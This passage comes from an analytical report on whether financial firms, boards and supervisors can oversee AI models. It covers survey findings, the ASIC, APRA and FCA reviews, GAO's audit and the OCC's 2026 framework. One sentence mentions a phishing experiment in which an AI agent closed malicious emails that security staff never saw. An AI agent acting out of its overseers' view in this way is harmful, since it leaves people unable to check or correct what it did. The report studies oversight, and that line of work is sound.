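A much wider survey has the same weaknesses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (April 2026) is based on answers from 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintechs (young, technology-based financial firms), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 companies that sell AI and 130 regulators. The Centre's partners, including the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, helped with the survey. Regulators and trade bodies were among those who circulated it, which probably favoured organisations already in touch with them. The survey averaged about four respondents per jurisdiction, too few to describe any one country.

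Of the 352 financial firms, 55% named the loss of human oversight as a leading risk of AI. Only data privacy (74%) and unreliable outputs (70%) ranked higher. Traditional institutions were the most concerned, at 60%, compared with 42% of regulators. The Centre groups this risk with "collective forgetting", which presumably means that an organisation loses the ability to do a job once machines do it. Banks have already experienced this with older systems, which might explain why they fear it more than fintechs do.

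The worry shows that firms have noticed the problem, but not that their own oversight is failing. The question was about AI in finance generally, and people see risks more easily in their industry than in their own department.

Talent was again one of the main constraints on firms' use of AI, along with poor data and old computer systems. Data and talent were also the top two barriers in the Centre's 2020 survey, so the talent shortage has lasted at least six years. The Centre found that fintechs differed from traditional institutions mainly in workforce preparedness and spending on AI. More fintechs had reached an advanced stage of AI use (47%, against 30% of traditional institutions), and more of them reported higher profits from it. This does not establish that preparing staff improves control, or even profit, because hiring programmers from the start will give a young firm both a well-prepared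 workforce and a lot of AI.

Some of the answers suggest that firms rate themselves too generously. Fifty-three percent of the financial firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI, yet these firms still reported a high level of maturity in generative and agentic AI. In a rich country, that budget would barely pay for one specialist. A firm can still use AI heavily on that budget, because subscriptions are cheap and the vendor does the engineering, but it may have no one to test the vendor's model or notice when it changes. Maturity here seems to mean how widely a firm uses the tools, and wider use may make it harder for the firm to do without the vendor.

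Among large institutions, 76% found it difficult to measure the value of their AI, compared with 55% across the industry. Large institutions may have more systems to measure, and more staff who have tried and learned how hard it is.

The Cambridge researchers also asked who should bear primary responsibility for AI. Only 18% of financial firms chose the regulated financial institution, while 35% preferred to decide case by case and 22% favoured sharing responsibility. British firms, for example, cannot pass responsibility to a vendor or an algorithm, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). But the firms were probably giving an opinion about how responsibility ought to work, so the 18% suggests they are reluctant to accept it more than that they don't know the rules.

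The most alarming figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. The research firm FT Longitude worked with Microsoft and SAS, which sells risk-management software to banks, to survey 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reported the results in October. Only 18% of the banks had AI governance fully in operation, 19% monitored their models for drift in real time, and 26% had no dedicated policy on AI model risk. 92% said that at least one large language model at their bank was developed or running outside formal governance.

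The sponsors gain if banks feel unprepared, and some of the measures fit that interest. For example, they count it as a shortcoming that only 36% of banks continuously retrain or update their models, but a bank that freezes its loan model until someone has tested the next version arguably has better control. The admission about language models is more believable, partly because it is embarrassing. The same is true of another answer, in which 63% said they would be willing to use a black box if it performed better than an explainable model. These bankers accept opacity at least partly by choice, so teaching them more about neural networks would not necessarily change their minds.

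### Inside Australian firms

Supervisors' reviews show more of what happens in firms than surveys do, but less than the word "inspection" suggests. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates how financial firms treat their customers. For *Beware the gap* (2024), ASIC asked 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms to list the AI systems affecting consumers that they were using or developing in December 2023. The firms listed 624. ASIC read their policies, asked how they managed the risks of each system, and met 12 of the firms in June 2024. It did not test how the systems affected customers. Like a survey, the review relied on firms knowing what AI they had, but ASIC could follow up on vague answers.

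Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop", but when ASIC asked what this meant, their answers differed. Some had a person make each decision with the model's output as one input. Others referred only exceptions to a person, and some were counting the people who had helped to train the model or who tested it from time to time. A survey that asked only whether a human was involved would have treated all of these as the same safeguard. The 2026 UK survey found that only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy, and that in most cases agents recommend and people decide. Those findings may be accurate, but they should be read with caution because similar answers to ASIC sometimes meant less human oversight than they suggested.

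The reverse happened with algorithmic bias. Very few firms mentioned it when ASIC asked about the risks of a particular system, but more could show they had dealt with it when ASIC asked about it by name. Some had probably done the work and not thought to mention it. But a manager who thinks of bias only when prompted will probably miss it in the next model if nobody asks.

One lender began using a model to predict which applicants would default. About ten months later, an internal report to a senior committee found that the developers had had a limited understanding of the outside platform they built it on. Critical parts of the documentation were missing, and the firm had no process for monitoring the model. The report called it a "black box with no ability to explain the variables in the scorecard". It also described the model as having been stable, but acknowledged that the firm could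 monitor it only to a limited extent, which made this weak reassurance. The lender kept using the model for several months, then replaced it with a simpler one whose scores it could explain.

This case is an imperfect example of complexity defeating managers. ASIC does not describe the model as especially complicated. Somebody at the lender understood the problem well enough to describe it accurately, and the report reached people who could act. They kept the model anyway, and the firm told ASIC that it planned to use more AI because it would otherwise fall behind competitors. The firm failed first by buying and building carelessly, and then by being slow to give up something that appeared to work.

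In another case, a firm soon noticed that a model was underestimating the risk of a group of customers, an error that costs a firm money. It changed the settings, and prices rose for the whole group. Other assessments later suggested that some of these customers could qualify for a lower price, but the firm kept using the adjusted model. ASIC saw no evidence that the firm had considered what this meant for its duty to treat customers fairly. The firm did not correct an error that cost its customers money, just as the German banks' loan estimates went uncorrected when the errors saved the banks capital.

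ASIC's review is now dated in one important respect, because most of the systems it covered used well-established techniques that gave explainable results, and generative AI made up only 5% of those in use. Only about half of the firms had updated their risk management for AI. In some cases, the firm could not name the technique behind a model because a vendor had built it. Firms had these gaps even though their staff could, in principle, have understood the typical model.

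### Boards that rely on the vendor's slides

Two years later, the other main Australian supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), reached a harsher conclusion about larger firms. APRA is responsible for the safety of banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 its staff examined a selection of the largest, and APRA (2026) reported their findings in a letter to the industry in April.

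The letter contains the most direct evidence on boards. APRA found that directors were keenly interested in what AI could do for productivity and customers, but many boards were still developing the technical literacy to challenge management on AI's risks. They relied too much on presentations and summaries from vendors, and did not look closely enough at how a model might behave unpredictably or how its failure would affect critical operations.

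Boards' reliance on vendors for information deserves more attention than directors' technical literacy. A director with no technical training could ask a vendor what happens to the bank's payments if the model stops working, and who outside the vendor has tested it. But even a director who has learned how neural networks train is poorly placed to object if the only information about them comes from the company selling one. In the 2026 UK survey, most firms also relied on vendors' assurances. If the board's information and the validator's evidence both come from the vendor, neither the board nor the validator has independent grounds for saying no.

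APRA found similar weaknesses below the board. Many risk and internal audit departments lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly where it involved agents, automated decisions or AI-written code. They often checked systems after they were already running, and relied on sample tests at a single point in time, which do not suit models that adapt and degrade. APRA also found that firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology" and so missed how it differed.

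If complexity weakens control, inspectors should find the poorest checking where the technology is most complicated, and APRA's account of the audit departments gives this some support. But agents and AI-written code are also the newest uses, so auditors may not have caught up yet. Because APRA visited the firms only once, it could not tell whether the gap will last. Its letter also gives no numbers, either for the "many boards" it mentions or for the firms APRA visited.

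The letter, whose heading referred to common weaknesses and expectations, was meant to change behaviour as well as describe it. A supervisor writing such a letter has a reason to emphasise faults, while a firm answering a survey has a reason to play them down. The average firm is probably somewhere between the two accounts, although the letter covered some of the largest institutions in Australia, which could afford to hire almost anyone.

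### The FCA's examples

There is less British evidence of this kind, but it is more recent. In October 2026 the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its contacts with industry, and its AI Lab, where firms try out AI systems with its help. Firms that volunteer for the AI Lab are unlikely to be the most careless, so the faults found there may be more common elsewhere.

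The FCA found that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to report them upwards or challenge a decision. Some firms also lacked a formal process to test, challenge and approve new uses of AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), a trade news report, adds that the FCA considered that many firms still invest too little in governance.

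These failings, such as being unable to say who may stop a chatbot, are organisational, and an experienced manager with no knowledge of AI could fix most of them. The FCA seems to take a similar view of competence. It expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand the risks of AI in their own area and to seek expertise where they lack it. It accepts that firms may not be able to explain a complex system in technical detail, and it criticised firms that explained how a model works without showing that customers were treated well.

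The FCA expects a manager to know the risks, but its 2024 survey with the Bank asked firms how well they understood the technology. Many managers at the 46% of firms that reported a partial understanding may therefore be competent by the FCA's standard, and some at the 34% that reported a complete understanding may not be.

It is uncertain how widespread the failings are. *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (Davidson, 2026) reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA had found problems at more than 200 firms and was ready to act on them. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), the FCA separately spoke to around 140 firms about technology risks in 2025 and concluded that they found it a "challenge" to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted the risks the firms had agreed to take.

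### Policies before launch, little watching afterwards

Firms' reports and supervisors' findings agree most closely that monitoring is weak after a system goes live. In the 2026 UK survey, firms commonly reported human approval, reviews before launch and checks on the vendor. Far fewer reported continuing monitoring or periodic review. APRA found that monitoring after launch was weak and that few firms continuously checked for model drift. The FCA found firms that had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. Firms have no obvious reason to invent this weakness, and the supervisors found it without relying on the survey, so it is probably real. It is also the weakness that matters most for models that a vendor can change at any time.

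The cause may be financial incentives more than a lack of competence. Reviews before launch get done because they have a deadline and a business unit waiting for the result. Monitoring has neither, and its benefit is hard to see because it consists of accidents avoided. The shortage of specialists that APRA found makes this worse, since a manager with one good validator will naturally assign that person to the next launch.

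A firm can have an AI policy without putting governance into practice. In the UK, 94% of respondents had AI policies or standards, but APRA found that few firms had put governance into practice, although most accepted that its existing rules covered AI. In 2023, ASIC found that some firms' policies consisted of guiding principles without clear standards. Only 12 of the 23 firms mentioned fairness or a related idea, and it was not always clear how staff were supposed to apply it.

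Staff use of unapproved AI tools shows the gap between policy and practice. APRA found that many firms relied on telling staff not to use these tools, or on catching them afterwards, and had not blocked the tools technically. The vendor-sponsored survey's finding that 92% of respondents had language models outside formal governance is consistent with this, even if the exact figure is too high.

Incomplete inventories also make the surveys' counts unreliable, because a firm can report only the AI it has listed. In 2024 UK firms expected "hidden" models, embedded in software they had bought for other reasons, to be among the fastest-growing risks. APRA found that firms often could not see the models and data behind the AI in software and developer tools, and it now expects every firm to keep an inventory of its AI tools and uses. Until those inventories are complete, survey counts are a lower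 limit, and the systems they miss are likely to be the ones that nobody has validated.

### Whether firms could switch a system off

Evidence from surveys and supervisors is equally discouraging about whether managers could stop a model. In the vendor-sponsored survey, 42% of banks had no defined "kill switch" for an AI model that crossed a set boundary. Many of the UK firms in the 2026 survey described their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. APRA found that some firms relied heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI, and that few had tested how they would switch to another.

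The Australian lender was eventually able to drop its black-box model because simple credit scorecards exist and work fairly well. A firm whose claims staff have come to depend on a language model has no such fallback, and another vendor's model might have different faults and would need its own validation. The fear of collective forgetting in the Cambridge survey is therefore reasonable, because a firm can lose the ability to stop using a model without anyone having decided to give it up.

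In June and July 2026, the Australian supervisors APRA and ASIC held nine meetings with more than 380 financial firms, mainly about the threat that advanced AI poses to computer security. In a joint paper in August, quoted in Mondaq's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*, they argued that the issue is no longer whether firms understand the risk of the most advanced AI, but whether they can make decisions and keep critical services running when incidents unfold faster and affect more parties. That is the right question for an emergency, but only four months earlier APRA had found many boards still short of the literacy they needed, and nothing in the paper's account of the meetings suggests that directors have gained it since. Boards need that literacy in an emergency too, because a board that does not know which systems depend on a model will struggle to decide which ones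 to turn off.

### Knowledge that nobody has tested

None of these surveys or reviews tested what managers know. The surveys recorded what firms were willing to report, and supervisors judged competence from documents, meetings and the questions boards asked or failed to ask. An experienced examiner can learn a lot by watching a board discuss a model. But the judgement depends on the examiner, and a director who asks fluent questions from a consultant's briefing may look more competent than one who says little but understands the business.

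None of them measured whether better-rated firms make fewer mistakes. To find out, someone would have to match each firm's answers with its later losses, complaints or withdrawn models. The Bank of England and the FCA already hold some of these records. Comparing each firm's answers from 2024 and 2026, using only firms that answered both times, would also remove the problem of the changing sample. If the firms that claimed complete understanding in 2024 had more trouble over the next two years than those that admitted to a partial one, the self-ratings would mislead supervisors.

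Examiners could test managers directly with little effort. An examiner could ask a director and the head of a business line, separately, which of their AI systems come from outside suppliers, when each last changed, what it does badly and who can turn it off, then compare their answers with each other and with the firm's inventory. Neither manager would need to explain how a neural network works. The test would not measure judgement, since a manager may know all the facts and misread what they mean, but it would replace the firm's opinion of itself with answers that examiners can check.

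## Whether supervisors have the competence

An examiner who asks a director what a model does badly also has to judge the answer, and many supervisory authorities doubt that their staff can. The State of SupTech Report of December 2025 surveyed 148 authorities around the world ("suptech" is software that supervisors use in their own work). Of these, 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation, and 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues give these figures in an article for S&P Global, a financial data and ratings company, written with Digital Transformation Solutions, which produced the survey with the Cambridge SupTech Lab.

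The 130 authorities in the Cambridge survey of April 2026 gave similar answers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked them what limited their monitoring of AI in finance, and split the results by national income:

| Constraint | Rich countries (51 authorities) | Emerging and developing economies (79) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited internal expertise or resources | 57% | 75% |
| Insufficient AI expertise | 41% | 62% |
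| Insufficient tools, infrastructure or data standards | 35% | 48% |
| Insufficient funding | 20% | 38% |
| No clear mandate or legal authority | 22% | 29% |
| Firms reluctant or slow to respond | 8% | 8% |
| No major constraint | 20% | 15% |

Across both columns, 70 of the 130 authorities (54%) lacked AI expertise, the same share as in the other survey. The match is only limited confirmation, because two Cambridge groups ran the surveys at about the same time and many authorities probably replied to both.

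These are self-ratings, like the firms' answers, but supervisors are more likely to understate their competence than overstate it, because they may hope that admitting weakness will win them a larger budget. Digital Transformation Solutions, which runs a platform for government technology, also gains if authorities feel they are behind. The broad result is still believable, because supervisors find it awkward to admit that they cannot judge what they supervise, and even in rich countries only one in five reported no major constraint.

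Hardly any authority blamed firms for being uncooperative. This is only partly encouraging, because firms will seldom refuse an examiner who doesn't know which test results to ask for.

The gap between rich and poor countries would matter less if firms in poorer countries used little AI. But in the Cambridge survey, financial firms in emerging economies reported deploying generative and agentic AI more widely than firms in rich countries, although fewer had reached the most advanced stage of AI use overall (9% against 19%). World Bank staff, in a summary printed with the survey, nonetheless link supervisors' limited capacity in poorer countries to the early stage of AI adoption in their markets. A bank in a poor country can rent a language model for very little, but its supervisor may need years to train someone who can assess the model.

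### Using AI and supervising it

The Cambridge survey also covered the authorities' own use of AI. It found that 48% were only exploring AI or barely engaged with it, and that the main obstacles to adoption were lack of training (48%) and lack of talent (47%). These figures mostly describe whether an authority can use AI to search its files or spot suspicious trades, although people often quote them as evidence about supervision of AI. An authority that uses little AI itself could still employ excellent judges of credit models.

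Estimates of how many authorities use AI depend heavily on the question asked. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), a trade journal's account of its own benchmarks, found that about three-quarters of 35 authorities used AI for supervision, up from 24% a year earlier. Fernández and colleagues report that only 2% of the 148 authorities, about three, had generative AI in sustained use, while 30% of financial institutions said they had fully deployed it. The two estimates for authorities can both be right, because Central Banking counts any use of AI for supervision and Fernández and colleagues count only sustained use of generative AI.

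The jump from a quarter to three-quarters in a year is a good reason to distinguish between the two abilities. Some of the increase may come from a change in which authorities replied, but staff can learn to use a summarising tool in a few weeks. Their ability to judge a bank's loan model probably did not triple as well. According to Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026), authorities use AI most widely to summarise and prepare documents, and 46% use it to analyse data.

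Fernández and colleagues argue that supervisors who adopt AI slowly will be less able to assess the models banks use. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from a think tank housed at the World Bank, urges authorities in emerging markets to develop their own AI capacity, partly so that they can assess firms' AI. The argument is strongest for authorities that build models. Staff who build a model to predict which banks will get into trouble have to choose the data, check for overfitting and notice when the predictions become less accurate, as a bank's validators do. The World Bank staff found that the authorities with more sophisticated uses had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years, since well before chatbots became common.

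Supervisors learn much less from buying an AI assistant. In the survey, authorities in rich countries were both further ahead in using AI (33% had reached an advanced stage, against 10% elsewhere) and less likely to lack the expertise to monitor it. But richer authorities can afford more software and better staff, so neither advantage necessarily causes the other.

AI can also help supervisors by saving time. One central bank told Fernández and colleagues that an AI agent had cut its risk reviews of supervised firms from a week to less than a day, and picked up issues that staff checking by hand might miss. Italy's securities supervisor used AI to cut its analysis of a green bond's disclosures from four hours to ten minutes. Neither account includes a count of what the software missed. An analyst who reads only what an agent flags won't see the problems it misses, just as the security staff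 in the phishing experiment would never have seen the malicious emails that the agent closed.

Many authorities also do not hold themselves to the discipline they expect of banks. In the SupTech survey, 37% had no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision, and only 3% had developed one specifically for suptech, according to American Banker's *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, an opinion piece. An authority that has never had to list its own models, test them and decide who may switch them off will find it harder to tell whether a bank routinely does these things or just has a well-written policy.

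Project Noor, which the Bank for International Settlements is developing with the FCA and Hong Kong's monetary authority, would have supervisors use AI methods to supervise AI. The Bank for International Settlements describes it in the Cambridge report as a prototype that would let supervisors check for themselves whether a bank's model is transparent, fair and robust. Examiners would then depend less on the bank's own documentation. However, Noor relies partly on explanation methods, which have the same weaknesses when examiners use them as when validators do. If an examiner's tool gave a different explanation from the bank's, the examiner would have reason to ask more questions but not enough evidence to reach a verdict. The robustness tests may prove more useful, because an examiner can see their results directly.

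### What comparing banks can reveal

The best reason to think that supervisors can cope with AI is that they have spent almost two decades approving the models that banks use to set their own capital. The German loan records show mixed results from this approval process. The approved models ranked borrowers better than the others did, so the process probably kept out some poor models, but it also let through the low estimates.

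More skilled examiners would not have helped much, because one model covers too few defaults for its errors to show reliably. In the earlier example, a model estimated a default rate of 0.38% on 1,000 loans when the true rate was 0.5%, and one year's data would reveal the error about 13% of the time. Suppose that 45 banks, the number that adopted the new approach in Germany, each have a model that makes the same error on 1,000 loans. Together the models would predict 171 defaults a year, when the average would be 225. With the same tolerance for false alarms, a supervisor who added up the banks' figures would detect the error about 98% of the time.

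The calculation assumes that defaults are independent, which they are not in a recession, and that the models err in the same direction, which they will if every bank gains from a low estimate. It also shows only that the banks are too optimistic as a group, not which ones are responsible. Still, a supervisor can look at every bank's results at once, which no bank's validator can do. For this, basic arithmetic and a rule that makes banks report in the same format would help more than expertise in neural networks.

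Few authorities gather the data they need to do this for AI. In the Cambridge survey, 24% collected data on how far firms had adopted AI, and 43% neither did so nor planned to within two years. Only 16% collected data on the risks of AI models and the quality of their data. Just 5% collected data on bias and discrimination, and 5% on AI systems that push markets in the same direction, a danger that no single firm can see.

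Examiners at an authority without such data can still ask each bank about its models, and some of the authorities supervise very little AI. But half of all the authorities named algorithmic bias among the leading risks of AI, and a lender can hardly tell whether its refusals are out of line with other lenders' without seeing theirs. Lack of expertise is a weak excuse for not collecting basic figures, although deciding what to do about them takes more skill.

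### Auditors, MPs and the limits of inspection

The surveys provide almost no information about the United States, because only two of the 130 authorities in the Cambridge survey operated in North America. The best outside assessment of US supervisors is *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its auditors read seven authorities' guidance and training records, and interviewed officials, firms and consumer groups. These methods do not test what an examiner can do with a model, but the auditors also collected examiners' findings.

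Between 2019 and 2023 the OCC reviewed the use of AI at seven large banks. Many had satisfactory risk management, but some had rated their machine-learning models as low risk, which meant fewer checks, and all seven provided limited information on their testing for bias. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, examined about 30 investment advisers. Most had no comprehensive policy on AI, and several had misrepresented their use of it. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions (member-owned lenders), reprimanded one whose AI program approved loans instantly without steps such as verifying the applicant's income.

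These are good findings, and experienced examiners could have made all of them without knowing how a neural network works. Anyone who understands lending can see the problem with not checking income. The American record therefore supports the view that supervisors can find many dangerous uses of AI by looking at what a system is allowed to do. It is weaker evidence that they could find a fault in how a model combines 300 inputs when the model has sensible limits and tidy paperwork.

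Some examiners also have little written guidance. GAO found that the NCUA's model risk guidance dated from 2016 and covered only interest rate risk models, though its examiners could consult other authorities' guidance. The NCUA promised to review current practice and give examiners and credit unions more clarity, according to *Government Accountability Office Report on AI and Financial Services*, a summary by the trade association America's Credit Unions. Two months later, NCUA staff told the board that guidance for particular uses of AI would work better, CU Times (2025) reported. The chairman, Kyle Hauptman, said at the same meeting, "There's a lot we're still learning about AI use at financial institutions".

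GAO was more satisfied with the banking authorities, because their guidance covered every type of model, including AI. But the Federal Reserve replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the new version leaves out generative and agentic AI. The OCC has since given its examiners some advice on AI, but an American examiner who finds a language model in a bank's lending department can no longer rely on the guidance that GAO praised.

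Even with more skilled staff, the NCUA would have no power to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions, although the banking authorities can examine many of their banks' suppliers. Credit unions typically cannot afford to develop AI themselves, so the people who understand their models mostly work for companies that the NCUA cannot inspect. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider giving the NCUA this power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025.

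The British Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which brings it under the direct oversight of the Bank of England and the FCA. The rules took effect after a policy statement in November 2024. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and asked it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. In April the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had made no designations.

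The committee's wider criticism was that the authorities were taking a "wait and see" approach and not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets. Reuters' *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that it wanted stress tests for market shocks caused by AI, and detailed FCA guidance on how consumer protection rules apply. These complaints concern the authorities' speed and willingness to act. Designing a stress test would require capable people, but none of these recommendations would add specialists to inspection teams.

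The Bank of England rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from its deputy governor for financial stability. According to the letter, the Bank had held three meetings with firms on obstacles to using AI and set up a consortium with industry to study problems such as explaining generative AI. Its supervisory arm had met twice with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms to discuss overfitting, independent validation and the monitoring of live models. The Bank was also working with the government's AI Security Institute on the risks from advanced agents, and with foreign counterparts on simulations of trading agents that might all sell at once.

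This is a respectable list, and the agenda for the risk officers suggests that somebody at the Bank understands validation well. But most of the items are conversations, in which the Bank depends on firms for much of what it learns. Breeden also notes that the industry has welcomed the Bank's flexible approach, but supervised firms are not the best judges of whether it is strict enough. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reported that after the replies the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent".

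### Who does the work

In seven pages, Breeden does not say how many AI specialists the Bank employs. There is little public data on supervisors' specialist staff, their pay or their vacancies, even though supervisors expect banks to show that their validators are adequate. GAO describes training courses, new hires and working groups at the American authorities, but its audit ended in May 2025, so it does not cover the departures since then. If the people who left include those who were trained, the authorities will have gained little from the training.

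In the Cambridge survey, 57% of authorities in rich countries said that limited expertise or resources held back their monitoring of AI, but only 20% blamed insufficient funding. These authorities may have money for posts that they cannot fill at public-sector salaries, or may be spending it on other work. In emerging economies, 38% of authorities blamed insufficient funding, and the World Bank staff report that many African authorities find it especially hard to attract and keep skilled people.

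IOSCO, the international body for securities supervisors, found in 2026 that authorities put outside hiring ahead of developing their own staff, and that training relied heavily on online and ad hoc courses, according to Disruption Banking, a trade news site. The findings concern the staff needed for supervisory technology (suptech), but an authority that wants to assess banks' AI will be recruiting the same people. Hiring is quicker than training, but technical recruits may know as little about banking as some of the technologists on bank boards. Some emerging-market authorities try to combine technical skill and knowledge of banking within the same supervisory team, which seems more sensible, though slow.

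Supervisors can also borrow experts. *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* (Wellington and Resch, 2025) describes a scheme run by the World Economic Forum and the Cambridge SupTech Lab that lends private-sector specialists to supervisors for short, remote projects. Mongolia's financial supervisor, for example, still did core tasks in Excel and by hand. A company that sells technology for regulatory reporting studied its work and drew up a plan that put automated reporting first.

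This may be what Mongolia needs, since an authority cannot compare banks if it has to retype their returns. But the supervisor was taking advice on what to buy from a company in that business, much as the Australian boards relied on their vendors' presentations. An authority needs at least one person on its staff who can judge such advice.

Software can help an authority do more with its existing staff. Federal Reserve examiners use an AI tool to search collections of 100 to more than 1,000 documents per bank, which they used to read by hand. Officials told GAO that this freed examiners for more complex work. Such tools help with the paperwork that makes up most of supervision, but they do not supply the judgement that the complex work requires.

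Three private-sector organisations told GAO that examiners without AI experience might burden firms with unwarranted examinations or penalties. These organisations have an interest in lighter supervision, but their concern is fair. An examiner who cannot tell a harmless oddity in a model from a dangerous one may demand a full explanation of both, and the bank may keep a worse scorecard to avoid having to explain a better model. Low competence can make supervision too strict at one bank and too lax at another, so the average severity of an authority's findings is a poor guide to its competence.

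### Whether skill shows in the results

No published study seems to link examiners' knowledge of AI to fewer losses or better treatment of customers. The nearest research is about the tools supervisors use. *Making suptech work*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, used survey data from 112 authorities in 97 countries to find out what leads them to adopt supervisory technology (suptech). Clear strategies and supportive organisation helped, and authorities that used public cloud services were more likely to have AI tools. The paper does not establish whether adopting suptech makes banks safer.

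Part of the difficulty is that a skilled authority can look like an unlucky one. The number of faults it reports is roughly:

faults found = reviews × share of reviews with a serious fault × share of those faults that examiners catch

The OCC issued 17 formal demands to fix problems with AI between its 2020 financial year and GAO's audit, or about three a year. That total alone doesn't show how competent its examiners are. To take invented figures, if one review in five involved a serious fault, examiners who caught 85% of the faults would produce 17 findings from 100 reviews, and examiners who caught 17% would produce the same number from 500. An authority that trained its examiners well would probably report more faults for a few years, and a legislator reading the figures might conclude that the banks had got worse.

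Past failures offer some evidence on how much skill matters, though none of it concerns AI. OCC examiners condemned the London Whale's trades once they reviewed the portfolio, and the German central bank already held the loan register that later exposed the low estimates. The OCC and the German supervisors needed the right figures and someone with the time and authority to follow them up. Examiners with more mathematics would not have helped much.

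## How firms and supervisors work together on AI

A bank that rents a language model does not know everything the vendor knows about the model, and examiners do not know everything the bank knows about how it is used. None of them can control the system alone, so they have to share what they know and agree on who checks what. They do this through official guidance, examiners' questions, public consultations and joint tests. In 2026 the technology outpaced several of these arrangements, most clearly in the United States.

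### American guidance without language models

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the model risk guidance of 2011. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. According to the OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers statistical and machine-learning models but not generative or agentic AI, which the authorities consider too novel and fast-changing. It also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules.

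Suppose a bank has a boosted-tree loan model, a language model that drafts credit proposals, and an agent that collects an applicant's payslip, runs the loan model and sends the offer. Only the loan model falls under the guidance. Validators could test it thoroughly and still miss the bank's main problem, such as an agent that sometimes gives the model last year's payslip.

The authorities had reasons for the exclusion. BPI and IIB (2026), trade bodies for large American banks and for foreign banks in the United States, say BPI complained in October 2025 that the old validation techniques were poorly suited to generative AI. GFMA (2026), which represents the world's big capital markets firms, gives the example that banks are supposed to check the data behind a model, but the few companies that supply most language models do not let banks see their training data. Staff who have to follow a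 rule they cannot meet will probably learn to complete the paperwork without doing the check.

But the authorities had no replacement ready for the models they excluded. They promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future", and three months later BPI and IIB still described this as a plan.

The new guidance is also softer. The authorities expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC promises that no bank will face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. This could weaken the staff who check a bank's models. A validator who thinks a model is not ready is more likely to persuade the head of lending if an examiner would raise the same objection. The head of lending can now answer that the guidance is optional. Examiners can presumably still object to a dangerous model, but they have to show that it is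 dangerous, which takes more skill than showing that the bank skipped a test.

By October the three authorities were asking banks about the technology they had left out, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources. They asked what limits banks place on their agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace a decision afterwards, how they would shut an agent down, and whether they use models developed in China. Both large and small banks received these questions, but the authorities were not yet telling them what to do, so the banks had to guess which answers would be good enough.

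### Banks' AI becomes "super intelligence"

The OCC went further on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin that introduced a framework for examiners. The title follows an executive order published on 2 October. The OCC now uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call AI, as well as for the technology's promise and potential. Researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than any person. Under the OCC's usage, a bank's boosted-tree loan model is a super intelligence, and a director who reads that the bank has 200 super intelligences may overestimate what they can do.

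The contents are more sensible than the name. The OCC groups sixteen components of control under six pillars, and puts two of the components (human controls and cybersecurity) under two pillars each:

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification |
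| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps critical work going | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, third-party risk, internal audit |

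An examiner could check the lending agent against these pillars in an afternoon. The agent may fetch payslips but not change the size of a loan. If it goes wrong, it could send bad offers to several hundred people before anyone notices, so a person approves each offer above a certain sum. A named manager receives the error reports, and staff can send applications through the old process if they have to stop the agent. The examiner can check all this without knowing how a neural network works. The last pillar is harder, because the examiner has to judge whether the bank's tests are extensive enough to support its claims.

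The OCC also offers an illustrative way to sort systems into risk tiers, based more on their potential consequences than on their technical sophistication. The framework's wording is permissive throughout. A bank's controls "could" become stricter as the stakes rise, and higher-risk uses "may" warrant more independent validation. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and expects to change it regularly. It discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a person then edited and approved it.

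All this leaves a lot to the individual examiner's judgment, and more than half of the world's supervisors say they lack expertise in AI. The OCC also issued the framework alone, whereas all three authorities had issued the April guidance. Two similar banks using the same language model could therefore face different questions if the OCC supervises one and the Federal Reserve supervises the other.

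### The FSB's second thoughts

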